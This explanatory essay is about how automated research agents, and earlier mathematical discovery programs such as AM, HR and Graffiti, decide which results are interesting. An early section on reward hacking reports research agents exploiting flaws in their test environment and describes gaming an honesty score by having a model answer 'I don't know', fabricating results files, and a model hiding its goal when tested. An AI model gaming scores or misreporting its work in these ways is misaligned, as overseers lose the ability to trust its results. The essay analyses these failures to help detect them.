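# Steering automated research agents toward interesting results rather than trivial or gamed output

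## Why does a research agent need a standard of what is interesting?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports findings with little human direction. Most current ones are language models that can write and run code. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In November, Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

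In these cases a person picks the task. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what the company's coding agents write. An agent that also made these choices would need a way to tell which findings are worth having. Researchers in automated mathematics use the term "interestingness measure" for a rule or score by which a program decides which ideas to keep, pursue or show.

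### The size of the search

A program can print endless true statements that interest nobody. For example, if *i* is any number computed for a network of points and lines, such as the length of its longest path, the program could print that *i* is at most *i* + 1, that *i* is at most *i* + 2, and so on.

More sensible procedures have the same problem. *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, reports that HR, a 1990s program that built new mathematical concepts from old ones, could often turn a single concept into around 20 others and could combine any pair into a third. Even without combining pairs, at 20 new concepts from each old one, a single starting concept leads to 8,000 in the third generation and 3.2 million in the fifth. Most of them are worthless. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025)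 describes a space of definitions and conjectures (statements proposed as true but not yet proved or refuted) in which most paths lead to trivial or dull mathematics. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) argues, from a formal model of language generation, that generating valuable mathematics provably requires generating trivia too. If that holds for real programs, someone will have to sort the output however good the generator becomes.

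The space of possible results is at least as large in the experimental sciences. An agent that can measure 1,000 behaviours of a language model has 499,500 pairs to check for a correlation, even before it varies the model, the prompts or the training. Many of those correlations will be real, but each takes computing time to test and a reader's attention once it is reported.

A program that is given its problem doesn't have to judge what is interesting. A theorem prover receives a statement and looks for a proof, while someone else decides whether the statement is worth proving. Finding worthwhile theorems is a separate challenge, which *Automated Theorem Generation in First-Order Logic by Construction from Triangular Standard Contradictions* (2026) credits the automated-reasoning researcher Wos with formulating. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI research in *Aligning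 Autoresearch*. The usual benchmarks for research agents supply the task, so they measure how well an agent pursues a goal that someone else has set, and leave out the earlier step of deciding what is worth measuring.

A discovery program invents concepts or conjectures instead of solving a given problem. Colton and colleagues point out that such a program often has to rate an idea as soon as it appears, even though the real worth of a piece of mathematics may not emerge until much later. Their example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which might have ended up in the appendix of a number theory textbook if it had been easy to prove. Any standard of interest is therefore partly a prediction of an idea's later worth.

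An agent may not need taste of its own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on a problem with an automatic score. They suggest that if taste only means choosing directions that turn out well, agents may be able to replace it with diversity, by trying many different things and keeping what scores well. This seems right wherever a trustworthy score exists, but the score is then the standard, and a person had to choose it.

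### Trivial, unfalsifiable and gamed results

A trivial result is true but adds nothing to what people already knew or could easily derive. Suppose an agent further trains a language model on conversations in which the assistant always agrees with the user, then reports that the model has become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The experiment may be flawless, with a control group and tight error bars, but it restates a known effect. The same report would have been news to someone who did not yet know that models pick up habits from such training. Because triviality depends on what the audience knows, no check on the experiment alone can detect it.

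An unfalsifiable claim is one that no feasible observation would count against. "This model has a hidden goal, which it conceals whenever anyone tests it" is compatible with every experimental result, because misbehaviour can be read as the goal showing and good behaviour as concealment. The claim becomes testable once its author names something that should not happen if it is true. The author might predict that the model will behave worse on tasks it takes for real use than on the same tasks labelled as tests. Equal behaviour would then count against the claim, unless the author replies that the model recognised the unlabelled tasks as tests, which would make the claim unfalsifiable again.

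Whether a test is feasible matters a good deal in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely place a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. So a claim about such a system can be definitely true or false, and researchers can describe the observation that would refute it, but no responsible person would run the test.

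Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Suppose an agent has to make a model more honest, as measured by a 500-question test that deducts a point for each false statement. The agent can get a perfect score by training the model to answer "I don't know" to everything, which makes the model useless. In practice, the agents of Wen and colleagues exploited flaws in their test environment that none of the researchers had predicted. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, an agent hacks when it obtains reward by subverting the measurement rather than by doing the task. Fabricating a results file is therefore hacking, but doing the real work with less computation is legitimate. A judge has to read the record of the agent's work to tell the difference, because the score doesn't show how the agent got it.

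Each of these failures can easily occur without the others. The sycophancy result is true, and the agent obtained it honestly. The perfect honesty score is gamed, but in a summary it would look like the most important finding of the year. The hidden-goal claim involves no score or cheating, and for all anyone knows it is correct.

A check that catches one failure may miss another. Comparing results with earlier literature removes restated effects, but a gamed result tends to look new because no legitimate method had scored so high. A held-out test, which uses data or tasks kept from the agent while it works, will catch an agent that has memorised the answers. It will not catch the "I don't know" trick if the new questions use the same scoring rule. It also won't filter out trivial results, because well-known effects replicate well, and it can't check a claim that makes no predictions.

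### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Automated alignment research uses research agents to find ways of making AI systems behave as intended. The motive is a shortage of people. Wen and colleagues write that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to work on them. The field also lacks a direct measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and turns to benchmarks that quantify common failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse).

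A benchmark of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Bowkis and colleagues list others. Researchers study "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw, and train probes to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. In every case, someone must judge how much one can infer from the proxy about the alignment of the system people will actually use.

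Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen without any cheating. Write the score of a method as *M* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its real value and *E* is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a quirk of the test. An agent that tries many methods and keeps the one with the highest *M* selects for high *E* as well as high *V*. If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected real value of a method that scores *m* is *m* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)). On average, half of the apparent gain is error if the variances are equal, and three quarters is error if *E* has three times the variance of *V*. A longer search finds higher scores, and the expected gap between score and real value grows with them. Reward hacking is worse because the agent raises *E* directly, so the score can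 reach its maximum while *V* stays the same or falls.

### What a score can settle

Some research problems have a score good enough to guide an agent's work. Wen and colleagues call a task outcome-gradable when its success can be measured from the result, and they chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has this property. In this problem, researchers try to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model provides. The score is the "performance gap recovered", which a computer can calculate quickly without human judgment. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, then a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points and scores 0.75.

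At the other end are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because the rule is hard to write down, but it is not hard to supervise, because people do it reliably and can teach a machine by example. On a hard-to-supervise task, people err in the same direction, so collecting more opinions does not cancel the mistakes, and an agent trained on human approval learns to make errors that humans miss. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists corrected that error through experiment and new theory, but alignment researchers may get no second attempt if a wrong assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system.

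Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering means judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough, which amounts to applying a standard of what is interesting. An agent needs this judgement more than any other to choose its own questions, but people cannot reliably teach it by marking the agent's answers.

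One response is to work only on problems whose results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, favour measurable failures partly because fixes can then be tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible human. This leaves less room for error in judging each fix, but someone still has to choose the benchmark, and that choice cannot be graded in the same way. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks designing metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and for purposes of automation groups it with conceptual work, which has no verifiable signal of what counts as progress. Li and colleagues, who had agents build benchmarks with varying amounts of human guidance, call deciding which problems are meaningful "a judgment we do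 not yet know how to delegate".

### Why conjecture-making programs are a useful precedent

The designers of early discovery programs faced this decision decades before research agents existed. They could not leave it to intuition, because a program discards a dull idea only if its code makes it do so. AM, Graffiti and HR, the best-known of these programs, all scored new concepts and conjectures by hand-designed measures of interest, as *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) recounts. Colton and colleagues compared five programs and found six general grounds for interest.

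Writing the standard as code exposes choices that a phrase like "find something interesting" hides. Colton and colleagues give the example of even prime numbers, of which there is only one, the number 2. One program might rate the concept highly because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only example, while another might discard it for having too few examples. Both judgments rest on the same count, and a reader of the code could see why they differ. A research agent given a vague goal will still make this kind of choice, but probably nobody will know how.

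Colton and colleagues point out a limit to the analogy. Pure mathematics has no experimental error, so a conjecture that fails in a few cases usually loses its interest, while in the physical sciences a result that held for 90% of the data would be noteworthy. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all graphs, but an agent that studies language models seldom gets such a clear answer. When a training method works on nine models out of ten, someone has to decide whether the failure on the tenth is noise or a refutation.

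## How did early discovery programs decide what was interesting?

AM, the oldest of the five programs that Colton and colleagues compared, explored elementary set theory and number theory. Lenat describes it in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976). The program had no theorem to prove or problem to solve. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and union, and its only tasks were to fill in missing information about them and define new ones.

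### AM's agenda

AM stored each concept as a record with 25 slots, for things like its definition, its examples, conjectures about it and a number for its worth. Most slots started empty. To fill them, AM used 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each rule paired a condition with one or more actions. When the condition held, the rule could add an entry to a slot, create a new concept or propose a task for later.

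Proposed tasks went onto an agenda, which could hold as many as 4,000 of them. A typical task was to check the examples of prime numbers. Each task came with reasons for doing it, and each reason had a rating from 0 to 1,000. AM combined these into a priority:

priority = *R* × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

Here *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, divided by 1,000 and capped at 1. In Lenat's example, the action "check" has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the bracketed term is 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give an *R* of 0.648, so the priority is 408. AM ran the task with the highest priority, added any new tasks to the agenda, and chose again. Tasks with higher priority also got more computing time and memory.

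AM's heuristics could turn a disappointing result into a new direction. AM once tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality and found only two equal pairs. It had a rule for generalising properties that hold in fewer than about one case in twenty, because a looser version might be more interesting. The rule led AM to propose the task of generalising equality, with a rating of 363 (three times the ratio of failures to successes). When AM loosened the equality of sets in the same way, it arrived at "has the same length as", a first step towards the natural numbers.

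Lenat called the priority formula an ad hoc guess, and his experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered, while a task's reasons and their ratings did. He had written each of the small formulas that produced those ratings by hand. AM treated each reason as a string of characters and could check only whether two strings were identical, so Lenat wrote that it "is fooled whenever the same reason reappears in disguised form". If the reason rated 500 in the example above were added again in different words, *R* would rise to 0.819 and the priority from 408 to 516, even though the repeated reason contained no new information about primes.

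### Interest by association

Some of AM's heuristics rated concepts directly. One marked a concept as "boring" if repeated attempts had turned up hardly any examples of it. Another raised a concept's score if all its examples happened to share a property that few things have. A third favoured any concept "closely related to the very interesting concept X". This third heuristic led AM to pursue divisors, because they are closely related to multiplication, which already had a high score.

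Colton and colleagues counted 43 heuristics in AM for judging how interesting a concept was, and 33 of them only passed along interest that came from somewhere else. Often it came from the user, who could interrupt AM and name a concept to direct the program toward it. This made a large difference because a session had room for only about 170 new concepts. Naming division, for example, greatly improved AM's chances of reaching prime numbers.

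Rules that spread interest from one concept to its relatives keep an exploration coherent, and mathematicians who have found one good idea also look nearby for more. But a worthless concept with a high score would raise its relatives' scores just as readily as a good one. Lenat's list of what AM defined includes primes, perfect squares and pairs of squares that add up to a square. It also includes the operation of deleting a structure from itself and the square roots of primes, both of which he marked as losers. He left out many other concepts, most of which, he wrote, "were real losers". Later critics disputed how much of AM's success its heuristics could explain.

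### Two programs that leaned on proof

Unlike AM, GT, a program for graph theory (the study of networks of points joined by lines), could prove theorems. *Learning and discovery* (Epstein, 1988) describes how GT defined each kind of graph by a recipe with three parts: one or more starting graphs, an operation that enlarges them, and conditions on where the operation applies. The recipe for a tree starts with a single point and repeatedly adds a new point joined to an old one. Every run of a recipe produces an example of that kind of graph, and GT could prove theorems by comparing recipes.

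Epstein gives a proof of this kind in *On the Discovery of Mathematical Theorems*. GT checked whether a graph in which every point has the same odd number of lines could have an odd number of points. The recipe for graphs with an odd number of points starts with one point and adds two at a time, so the total stays odd. The recipe for graphs whose points all have the same odd number of lines starts with two points and adds an even number each time, so the total stays even and no graph can satisfy both.

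GT rated its possible projects but didn't rate the concepts themselves. It looked for links between existing concepts before it invented new ones, and it rejected new definitions that didn't do what they were created to do. For example, it rejected a supposed special case that quickly produced more examples than its parent concept had. It also rejected supposed generalisations that produced nothing beyond the parent's known examples, and recipes that stopped producing examples after a step or two.

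These tests take little computation and catch much of the junk, but not all of it. Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, recalls that GT once generated many examples of a "new" concept and proved many theorems about it. The concept turned out to be graphs with no lines, which shows that a program can produce many examples and correct proofs without discovering anything.

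Unlike the other programs, the geometry program of Rajiv Bagai and colleagues hardly needed to score ideas. As Colton and colleagues describe it, the program started from an empty page and added one point or one relation at a time, such as "these two lines are parallel". After each new relation, it conjectured that the resulting diagram was impossible to draw and passed the conjecture to a theorem prover. If the prover succeeded, the program recorded a theorem and abandoned the diagram. Otherwise it kept the diagram and built on it. For instance, adding the relation that a parallelogram's diagonals are parallel gives the theorem that they cannot be parallel. Because the program took the smallest steps first, it tended to find general theorems before their special cases and so produced fewer redundant theorems.

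### How HR built concepts and tested conjectures

HR drew on all of these ideas and measured interest in the most detail. Much of its work was in group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, written *a* \* *b*, that satisfies three conditions. The twelve hours on a clock face, combined by addition, form a group. Adding twelve o'clock to any hour leaves that hour unchanged, and every group has such an "identity" element.

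HR stored each concept as a definition and a data table of examples. In the table for the group operation, each row contains a group's name and three elements *a*, *b* and *c* for which *a* \* *b* = *c*. A production rule turns one or two existing tables into a new one, and HR works out the new definition from the old. HR had eight production rules when Colton, Bundy and Walsh described it in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, and ten by the time of their survey.

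| Production rule | What it does | Example of a concept it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Drops columns | Pairs *a*, *b* for which some *c* equals *a* \* *b* |
| Match | Keeps rows where chosen columns are equal | Elements for which *a* \* *a* = *a* |
| Forall | Keeps entries that occur with every element | Pairs *a*, *b* for which *a* \* *b* = *c* whatever *c* is |
| Negate | Lists the rows that are missing from a table | Triples for which *a* \* *b* is not *c* |
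| Conjunct | Keeps rows that satisfy two tables at once | Triples for which *a* \* *b* and *b* \* *a* are both *c* |
| Size | Counts rows | For each *a*, the number of pairs *b*, *c* with *a* \* *b* = *c* |
| Split | Keeps rows that contain a chosen number | Elements for which that count is 2 |
| Compose | Replaces a column by the output of a function | Triples for which the inverse of *a*, combined with *b*, gives *c* |

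Three steps produce a standard concept in algebra, the Abelian group. Conjunct gives the triples in which *a* \* *b* and *b* \* *a* both equal *c*. Exists then drops *c*, leaving the pairs that give the same result in either order. Forall keeps only the groups in which every pair does so. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* generalises this scheme.

HR needed little extra work to make conjectures. It compared each new table with the old ones, and if two were identical, it conjectured that their definitions were equivalent. For example, the table of elements for which *a* \* *a* = *a* matches the table of identity elements. HR then passed the conjecture to the theorem prover Otter, usually with a limit of ten seconds for each part of the proof. If Otter failed, another program, MACE, searched for a small counterexample.

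HR could start with the group axioms and a one-element group. From that one example it conjectured that all groups are Abelian, and MACE found a counterexample, a group of six elements in which the order of combination matters. HR added that group to its data and recalculated every table. The set of examples stayed small but useful because each new group was a counterexample to a conjecture that held for all the earlier ones.

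### How HR scored its results

HR built new concepts from the best of the old ones, so it needed a way to rank them. Three measures applied when the user had no particular target:

- Parsimony is inversely proportional to the size of the data table, so a concept that describes each group briefly does well.
- Complexity is inversely proportional to the number of steps it took to build the concept. Despite the name, simple concepts get the high scores.
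- Novelty depends on how a concept sorts the known groups into categories. "Abelian" sorts them into two. The more concepts that produce the same sorting, the lower the novelty of each.

HR scaled each measure to between 0 and 1 and took a weighted sum, using weights the user chose. It usually re-ranked its concepts after every ten new ones.

For conjectures, the main measure was surprisingness, which compares the construction paths of the two concepts that HR conjectures are equivalent. A concept's construction path is the list of concepts used to build it, including the concept itself. In the survey's version, surprisingness is the proportion of concepts that appear in only one of the two paths.

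A simplified example uses two definitions of the primes among whole numbers from 2 upwards. The first goes from whole numbers to divisors, then to the number of divisors, then to numbers with exactly two divisors. The second goes from whole numbers to divisors, then to numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves, then to numbers with no such divisor. Of the six different concepts, four appear in only one definition, so the surprisingness is 4/6, or 0.67. Two definitions that shared four concepts and differed only in the last step would score 2/6.

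HR's earlier version counted the unshared concepts, which would give 4 in the first case. But a count ignores shared concepts, so two long definitions with 20 shared concepts and 4 unshared ones also score 4, although they look nearly the same. For that pair, the proportion of unshared concepts is only 4/24.

Neither version measures what a mathematician would call surprise. HR started with the identity element, so the path to that concept shares nothing with the path to "elements for which *a* \* *a* = *a*". The conjecture that the two concepts are the same would get the maximum proportion, 1, yet its proof takes one line. HR therefore also measured difficulty by the length of Otter's proof. It then used the conjectures' scores to help rank the concepts they mentioned.

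Colton and colleagues tested whether this ranking helped. They gave HR two hours to build a theory in each of three algebras, using three ways of choosing what to build on next: the ranking, a random choice and an exhaustive search. The ranking gave novelty a weight of 25% and the interest of a concept's theorems 75%, split equally between surprisingness and difficulty. In group theory, the average proof length was 13.6 with the ranking and 8.8 with random choice. Average surprisingness was lower with the ranking, at 1.7 compared with 2.1.

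The other two algebras showed the same pattern. Each condition was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but it is striking that random choice did better on a quality that made up over a third of the score. Colton and colleagues explain that the ranked search concentrated on a few concepts, while the random search explored more widely and so found more varied conjectures.

### Six grounds for interest

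Colton and colleagues extracted six general measures from the five programs. The first is empirical plausibility. The program checks a conjecture against its stored examples and normally drops it if any example contradicts it, which removes false statements before a prover spends time on them. AM sometimes repaired the statement instead, so that "all primes are odd" became "all primes except 2 are odd". This is harmless when anyone can confirm that 2 is the only exception, but an experimenter who excluded awkward results in the same way could rescue almost any hypothesis.

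Passing the check is only weak evidence that a conjecture is true. Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* describes a conjecture about refactorable numbers, numbers divisible by their own number of divisors (12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12). The conjecture held for every case up to 1,000,000, but Colton eventually reported three counterexamples, the first of which was 36,360,900. A later program, NumbersWithNames, graded the plausibility of conjectures about number sequences, ranking them by the probability that the pattern would have arisen if the numbers had been picked at random. This is similar to a significance test.

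Novelty tests remove repetition. For a conjecture, the program checks whether it has made the same statement before, perhaps in a different form, and whether the statement follows from a stronger one. Before accepting that *P* and *R* together imply *Q*, HR tried to prove that *P* alone or *R* alone implies *Q*, and if either was true it kept that result instead. Graffiti, the graph-theory program, required each new conjecture to improve on all its earlier ones for at least one known graph. To test the novelty of concepts, HR used the sorting measure described above.

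These are all measures of novelty relative to the program's own memory. HR came up with the refactorable numbers by itself, and they were missing from an online encyclopedia of more than 47,000 number sequences. HR's developers found nothing in the literature either and believed the concept was new, but they later discovered that two mathematicians had defined it in 1990.

Besides HR's comparison of paths, the programs had cruder ways to ensure surprisingness, which mostly removed tautologies. A statement such as "not not-*p* is equivalent to *p*" is true whatever *p* means. HR avoided this one by never applying the negate rule twice in a row, and GT never checked whether a concept included its own special case. Only AM scored concepts for surprisingness, giving a higher score to those with a property that their parent concepts lacked.

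Applicability is the share of stored examples to which an idea applies. There are 25 primes among the numbers from 1 to 100, so the applicability of "prime" is 0.25. For a conjecture, the program counts the examples that meet its conditions, which exposes statements that are true only because nothing meets their conditions. "Every odd number divisible by 4 is a perfect square" has no counterexamples, but its applicability is zero. When applicability was low, AM and GT tried to generate more examples. If they found none, they conjectured that none exist, which can be a worthwhile result about an otherwise useless concept. Low applicability isn't always bad. HR's parsimony measure favoured concepts with small tables, which apply to fewer examples.

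The fifth ground is comprehensibility, which a program can estimate by counting the steps or the earlier concepts in a definition. This filters out results that no reader would have the patience to work through. When forming theories, HR usually did not build on concepts with a complexity above 5, partly because Otter was unlikely to prove results involving longer definitions in the time allowed. The survey recommends looking for conjectures that are understandable but not trivial to prove, so a program should not simply prefer short and easy statements.

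The last measure, utility, is how well a result serves the user's purpose. In GT, the user could name a concept that every conjecture had to involve. HR could score concepts by how close they came to sorting groups the way the user wanted. Utility removes results that may be true, new and readable but are irrelevant to the user's goal.

### Pruning, directing and defining

A program can apply the same measure at three points. It can prune the output so the user never sees low-scoring results, direct the search so the program builds on high-scoring ideas first, or define the search space so the program never constructs certain ideas at all. HR's complexity measure served all three purposes in turn. It first hid complicated results from the user, then became part of the ranking, and finally limited how many steps HR could use to build a concept.

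Each move saves more work than the one before, but also makes a bad measure more harmful. A user who suspects that the pruning is too harsh can look through the discarded results. With a fixed limit on steps, the user can't check for mistakes this way, because the program never produces a concept that lies even one step beyond the limit. Some measures are also hard to build into the search. Nobody knew how to make a search produce only surprising conjectures, because a program has to make a conjecture before it can compare the two construction paths.

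Colton and colleagues also distinguish immediate measures from evolving ones. HR calculated a concept's surprisingness and complexity once and never changed them, but its novelty could change over time. For example, a concept that sorted the groups in a unique way lost three quarters of its novelty score once three other concepts had produced the same sorting. Scores could also change when MACE supplied a counterexample, because HR then recalculated its tables and every concept's parsimony and novelty. In AM and HR, a concept also became more interesting as the program found conjectures about it.

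### Giving the program a definite task

Discovery programs must first judge how interesting an idea is before anyone has investigated it. Evolving measures of interestingness reduce this problem but can't remove it. Even a proof doesn't settle whether a result is interesting because, as Colton points out, results that computers have already proved may have applications that nobody has noticed yet.

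HR could badly underrate conjectures because its measure of interest depended partly on what its tools could settle. If neither Otter nor MACE settled a conjecture in time, HR gave it a difficulty score of 0, which also lowered the scores of the concepts in it. Colton and colleagues acknowledged that these open conjectures were probably the most difficult and interesting of all, but scored them at 0 because HR could do little more with them.

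The first advice in the survey's summary is therefore to give a concept or conjecture a definite task wherever possible and design the measures around it. The other measures are for when there is no such task. In HR, for example, one such task was to tell groups apart. There are eight essentially different groups with up to six elements, which makes 28 pairs to distinguish. HR's "discrimination" measure is the share of those pairs that a concept separates. Counting the elements separates 26 of the 28, because there are two groups of four elements and two of six. Asking whether a group is Abelian separates only seven pairs, because only one of the eight groups is non-Abelian.

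HR found a function that separates all 28 pairs of groups. It counts the triples in a group for which *a* \* *b* = *c* and *b* \* *c* = *a*, giving 1, 4, 3, 8, 16, 5, 12 and 18 for the eight groups. HR's developers had not expected anything so simple to work. Because the eight numbers are all different, anyone could see that the function worked without predicting its future importance.

A task narrows the search. The novelty measure rewards concepts that sort the groups in new ways, while a target rewards one particular sorting, so the two conflict. Users of HR often handled this by setting one of the weights to zero.

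## Why did Graffiti's conjectures hold mathematicians' attention?

Graffiti's conjectures were mostly inequalities between numbers that describe a graph, though some were in geometry, number theory and chemistry. Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote the program in the mid-1980s, and Ermelinda DeLaViña worked on it with him in the early 1990s. Larson's *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making* describes Graffiti as the first program to make new conjectures that were relevant to questions mathematicians were already asking.

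### Inequalities between invariants

A graph invariant is a number that depends only on how a graph's points connect, not on how someone draws or labels the graph. The number of points is one example. Another is the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. If the points are people and each line joins two who have quarreled, the independence number is the size of the largest group in which no two have quarreled.

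No known method computes the independence number efficiently for every large graph, so mathematicians look for upper and lower bounds, ideally ones that are easy to compute. A program searching for the largest independent set can also use bounds to skip branches that cannot improve on the best set found so far.

Graffiti stored a collection of graphs, generated inequalities between their invariants and kept those that held for every stored graph. Fajtlowicz published these in a running list called *Written on the Wall*. Conjecture 18 is that a graph's chromatic number plus its radius is at most the largest number of lines at any point plus the number of points with that many lines. The chromatic number is the fewest colours that give any two points joined by a line different colours, and the radius is the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach all the others. For five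 points in a ring, the inequality is 3 + 2 ≤ 2 + 5.

A program can easily produce too many inequalities of this form. DeLaViña's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* describes an early version that could put a sum of two terms on each side, using 20 invariants and the number 1. That allows 231 sums and more than 53,000 inequalities between them. Many are true and obvious, and over half of the program consisted of rules for deleting trivial or dull conjectures. The problem is older than Graffiti. Larson recounts that Hao Wang had to stop a logic program in the late 1950s because it printed so many theorems.

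### Three filters

Fajtlowicz named three of his filters beagle, echo and Dalmatian. The beagle filter placed all possible terms in a tree and rejected an inequality if its two sides were too close together in the tree. This removed statements such as *i* ≤ *i* + 1, but it could also remove a useful inequality whose two sides looked alike.

The echo filter applied when the user wanted conjectures about a special class of graphs, such as regular graphs, in which every point has the same number of lines. It rejected a candidate as too general if the candidate also held for the stored graphs outside the class.

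The Dalmatian test, which Fajtlowicz added in the early 1990s, largely replaced beagle. It keeps a new upper bound only if the bound holds for all the stored graphs and is lower than every earlier bound for at least one of them. Larson states the test with a strict inequality, while Colton and colleagues print a version that also accepts ties, which would let the same bound in twice.

Graffiti stored only graphs that had refuted an earlier conjecture, which kept the collection small, as in HR. A person or another program could supply each counterexample, and every later conjecture had to hold for it.

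### The Dalmatian test with numbers

Suppose the program has stored a triangle, a 5-cycle (five points in a ring) and a star with four leaves (a centre joined to four outer points). It considers four candidate upper bounds on the independence number, in the order below. Here *n* is the number of points, the matching number is the most lines one can choose without any two sharing a point, and the minimum degree is the smallest number of lines at any point.

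| Quantity | Triangle | 5-cycle | Star | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 4 | (the target) |
| *n* − 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Kept, as the first bound |
| *n* − matching number | 2 | 3 | 4 | Kept, for the 5-cycle |
| *n* − minimum degree | 1 | 3 | 4 | Kept, for the triangle |
| *n* | 3 | 5 | 5 | Rejected |

All four candidates hold for the three graphs. A bound of *n* − 2 would fail for the star, because it gives 3 and the star's independence number is 4. The last candidate, *n*, holds for every graph, but it fails the test because it doesn't improve the bound for any of the three.

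The second bound makes the first redundant, since *n* − 1 is no longer the best bound for any of the graphs. The third then makes the second redundant by matching it on the 5-cycle and the star and beating it on the triangle, which leaves only *n* − minimum degree. Graffiti moved redundant bounds to a second list and reconsidered them first if a counterexample refuted a bound on the main list. Every bound on the main list must be the best for at least one stored graph, so the list can never have more bounds than there are stored graphs.

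Which bounds Graffiti keeps depends on both the order of events and the choice of graphs. For a path of four points, whose independence number is 2, the matching bound gives 2 and the minimum-degree bound gives 3. With that path in the collection, Graffiti would have kept both bounds. But the path refutes neither bound, so neither would cause Graffiti to store it. Both bounds are theorems, and the discarded one is better for some graphs.

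### What mathematicians did with the conjectures

Colton and colleagues reported around 2000 that over 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures, and later counts were about 80. Some of the best-known graph theorists worked on them. Fan Chung proved that in a connected graph the average distance between points is at most the independence number. Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved that the radius is also at most the independence number.

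Many of the conjectures were false. *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti* (Brewster, Dinneen and Faber, 1995) tested about 200 of the program's more than 700 conjectures on every graph with ten or fewer points and refuted over 40. *On some conjectures of Graffiti* (Bollobás and Riordan, 1998) proved one conjecture about chromatic numbers and disproved four. Since a refutation could be as publishable as a proof, a count of papers measures how many conjectures seemed worth settling.

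The Dalmatian test can't account for all of this. Larson and Van Cleemput (2015) point out in *Automated Conjecturing I* that some of Graffiti's best-known conjectures, including the two above, came before the test. A later program that used the test reproduced them, so the test doesn't seem to block good conjectures. Its clearest contribution was to cut the output from thousands of statements in the first version to a list that people could read.

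### The human share

Fajtlowicz chose the invariants, left out conjectures he could prove easily, removed some that stronger ones had made redundant, and sent promising ones to specialists. Readers of *Written on the Wall* therefore saw the conjectures that remained after a working graph theorist had looked for easy proofs. His judgement and letters probably contributed as much as the program did to some of the 60 papers.

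Larson thinks the choice of invariants was a key reason for the program's success, because mathematicians already wanted bounds for many of them. Fajtlowicz disagrees. Some evidence for Larson's view comes from geometry, where Graffiti conjectured that the line bisecting a triangle's angle is never longer than the line from the same corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. No research followed, which Larson and Van Cleemput attribute to a lack of interest in bounds for either length. But the inequality is a standard exercise, so it might have attracted no research anyway.

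Graffiti had more effect in chemistry, where people did have a question: what makes a fullerene, a closed cage of carbon atoms, stable? There are 1,812 mathematically possible fullerenes with 60 atoms, but only one appears in experiments. Larson reports that one of Graffiti's conjectures led him and Fajtlowicz to the best predictor of stability then known, a low independence number.

An invariant doesn't always need to have attracted interest already, though. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) notes that Fajtlowicz introduced the harmonic index, a sum over the lines of a graph, through Graffiti in 1987. Researchers in chemical graph theory later found it relevant to molecular branching. A rule that admitted only invariants already of interest would have excluded it.

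### A general version of the test

Larson and Van Cleemput rebuilt the Dalmatian test as an open-source program that works on any objects with numerical properties, which need not be mathematical. The user supplies the objects, the invariants and the one to bound. The program builds formulas from simple to complex, applies the test, and removes bounds that have become redundant. Someone then looks for a counterexample, by hand or by computer, and the cycle starts again. The two researchers drew four conclusions from their experiments:

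1. A successful discovery rule can work in many areas of mathematics.
2. Good conjectures can come from very little data.
3. Discovery programs should aim at questions that mathematicians already have.
4. The developers of such a program need no expertise in the area.

The best evidence for the first two comes from number theory. Larson and Van Cleemput started the program with a single example, the number 4, and asked for lower bounds on the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes. Its first conjecture was that there are at least 1/*d* ways, where *d* is the number of digits. Because the number of ways is a whole number, this is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that there is always at least one way. The second conjecture, that there are at least *d* − 1 ways, is stronger for large numbers. Both hold for even numbers up to 1,000,000.

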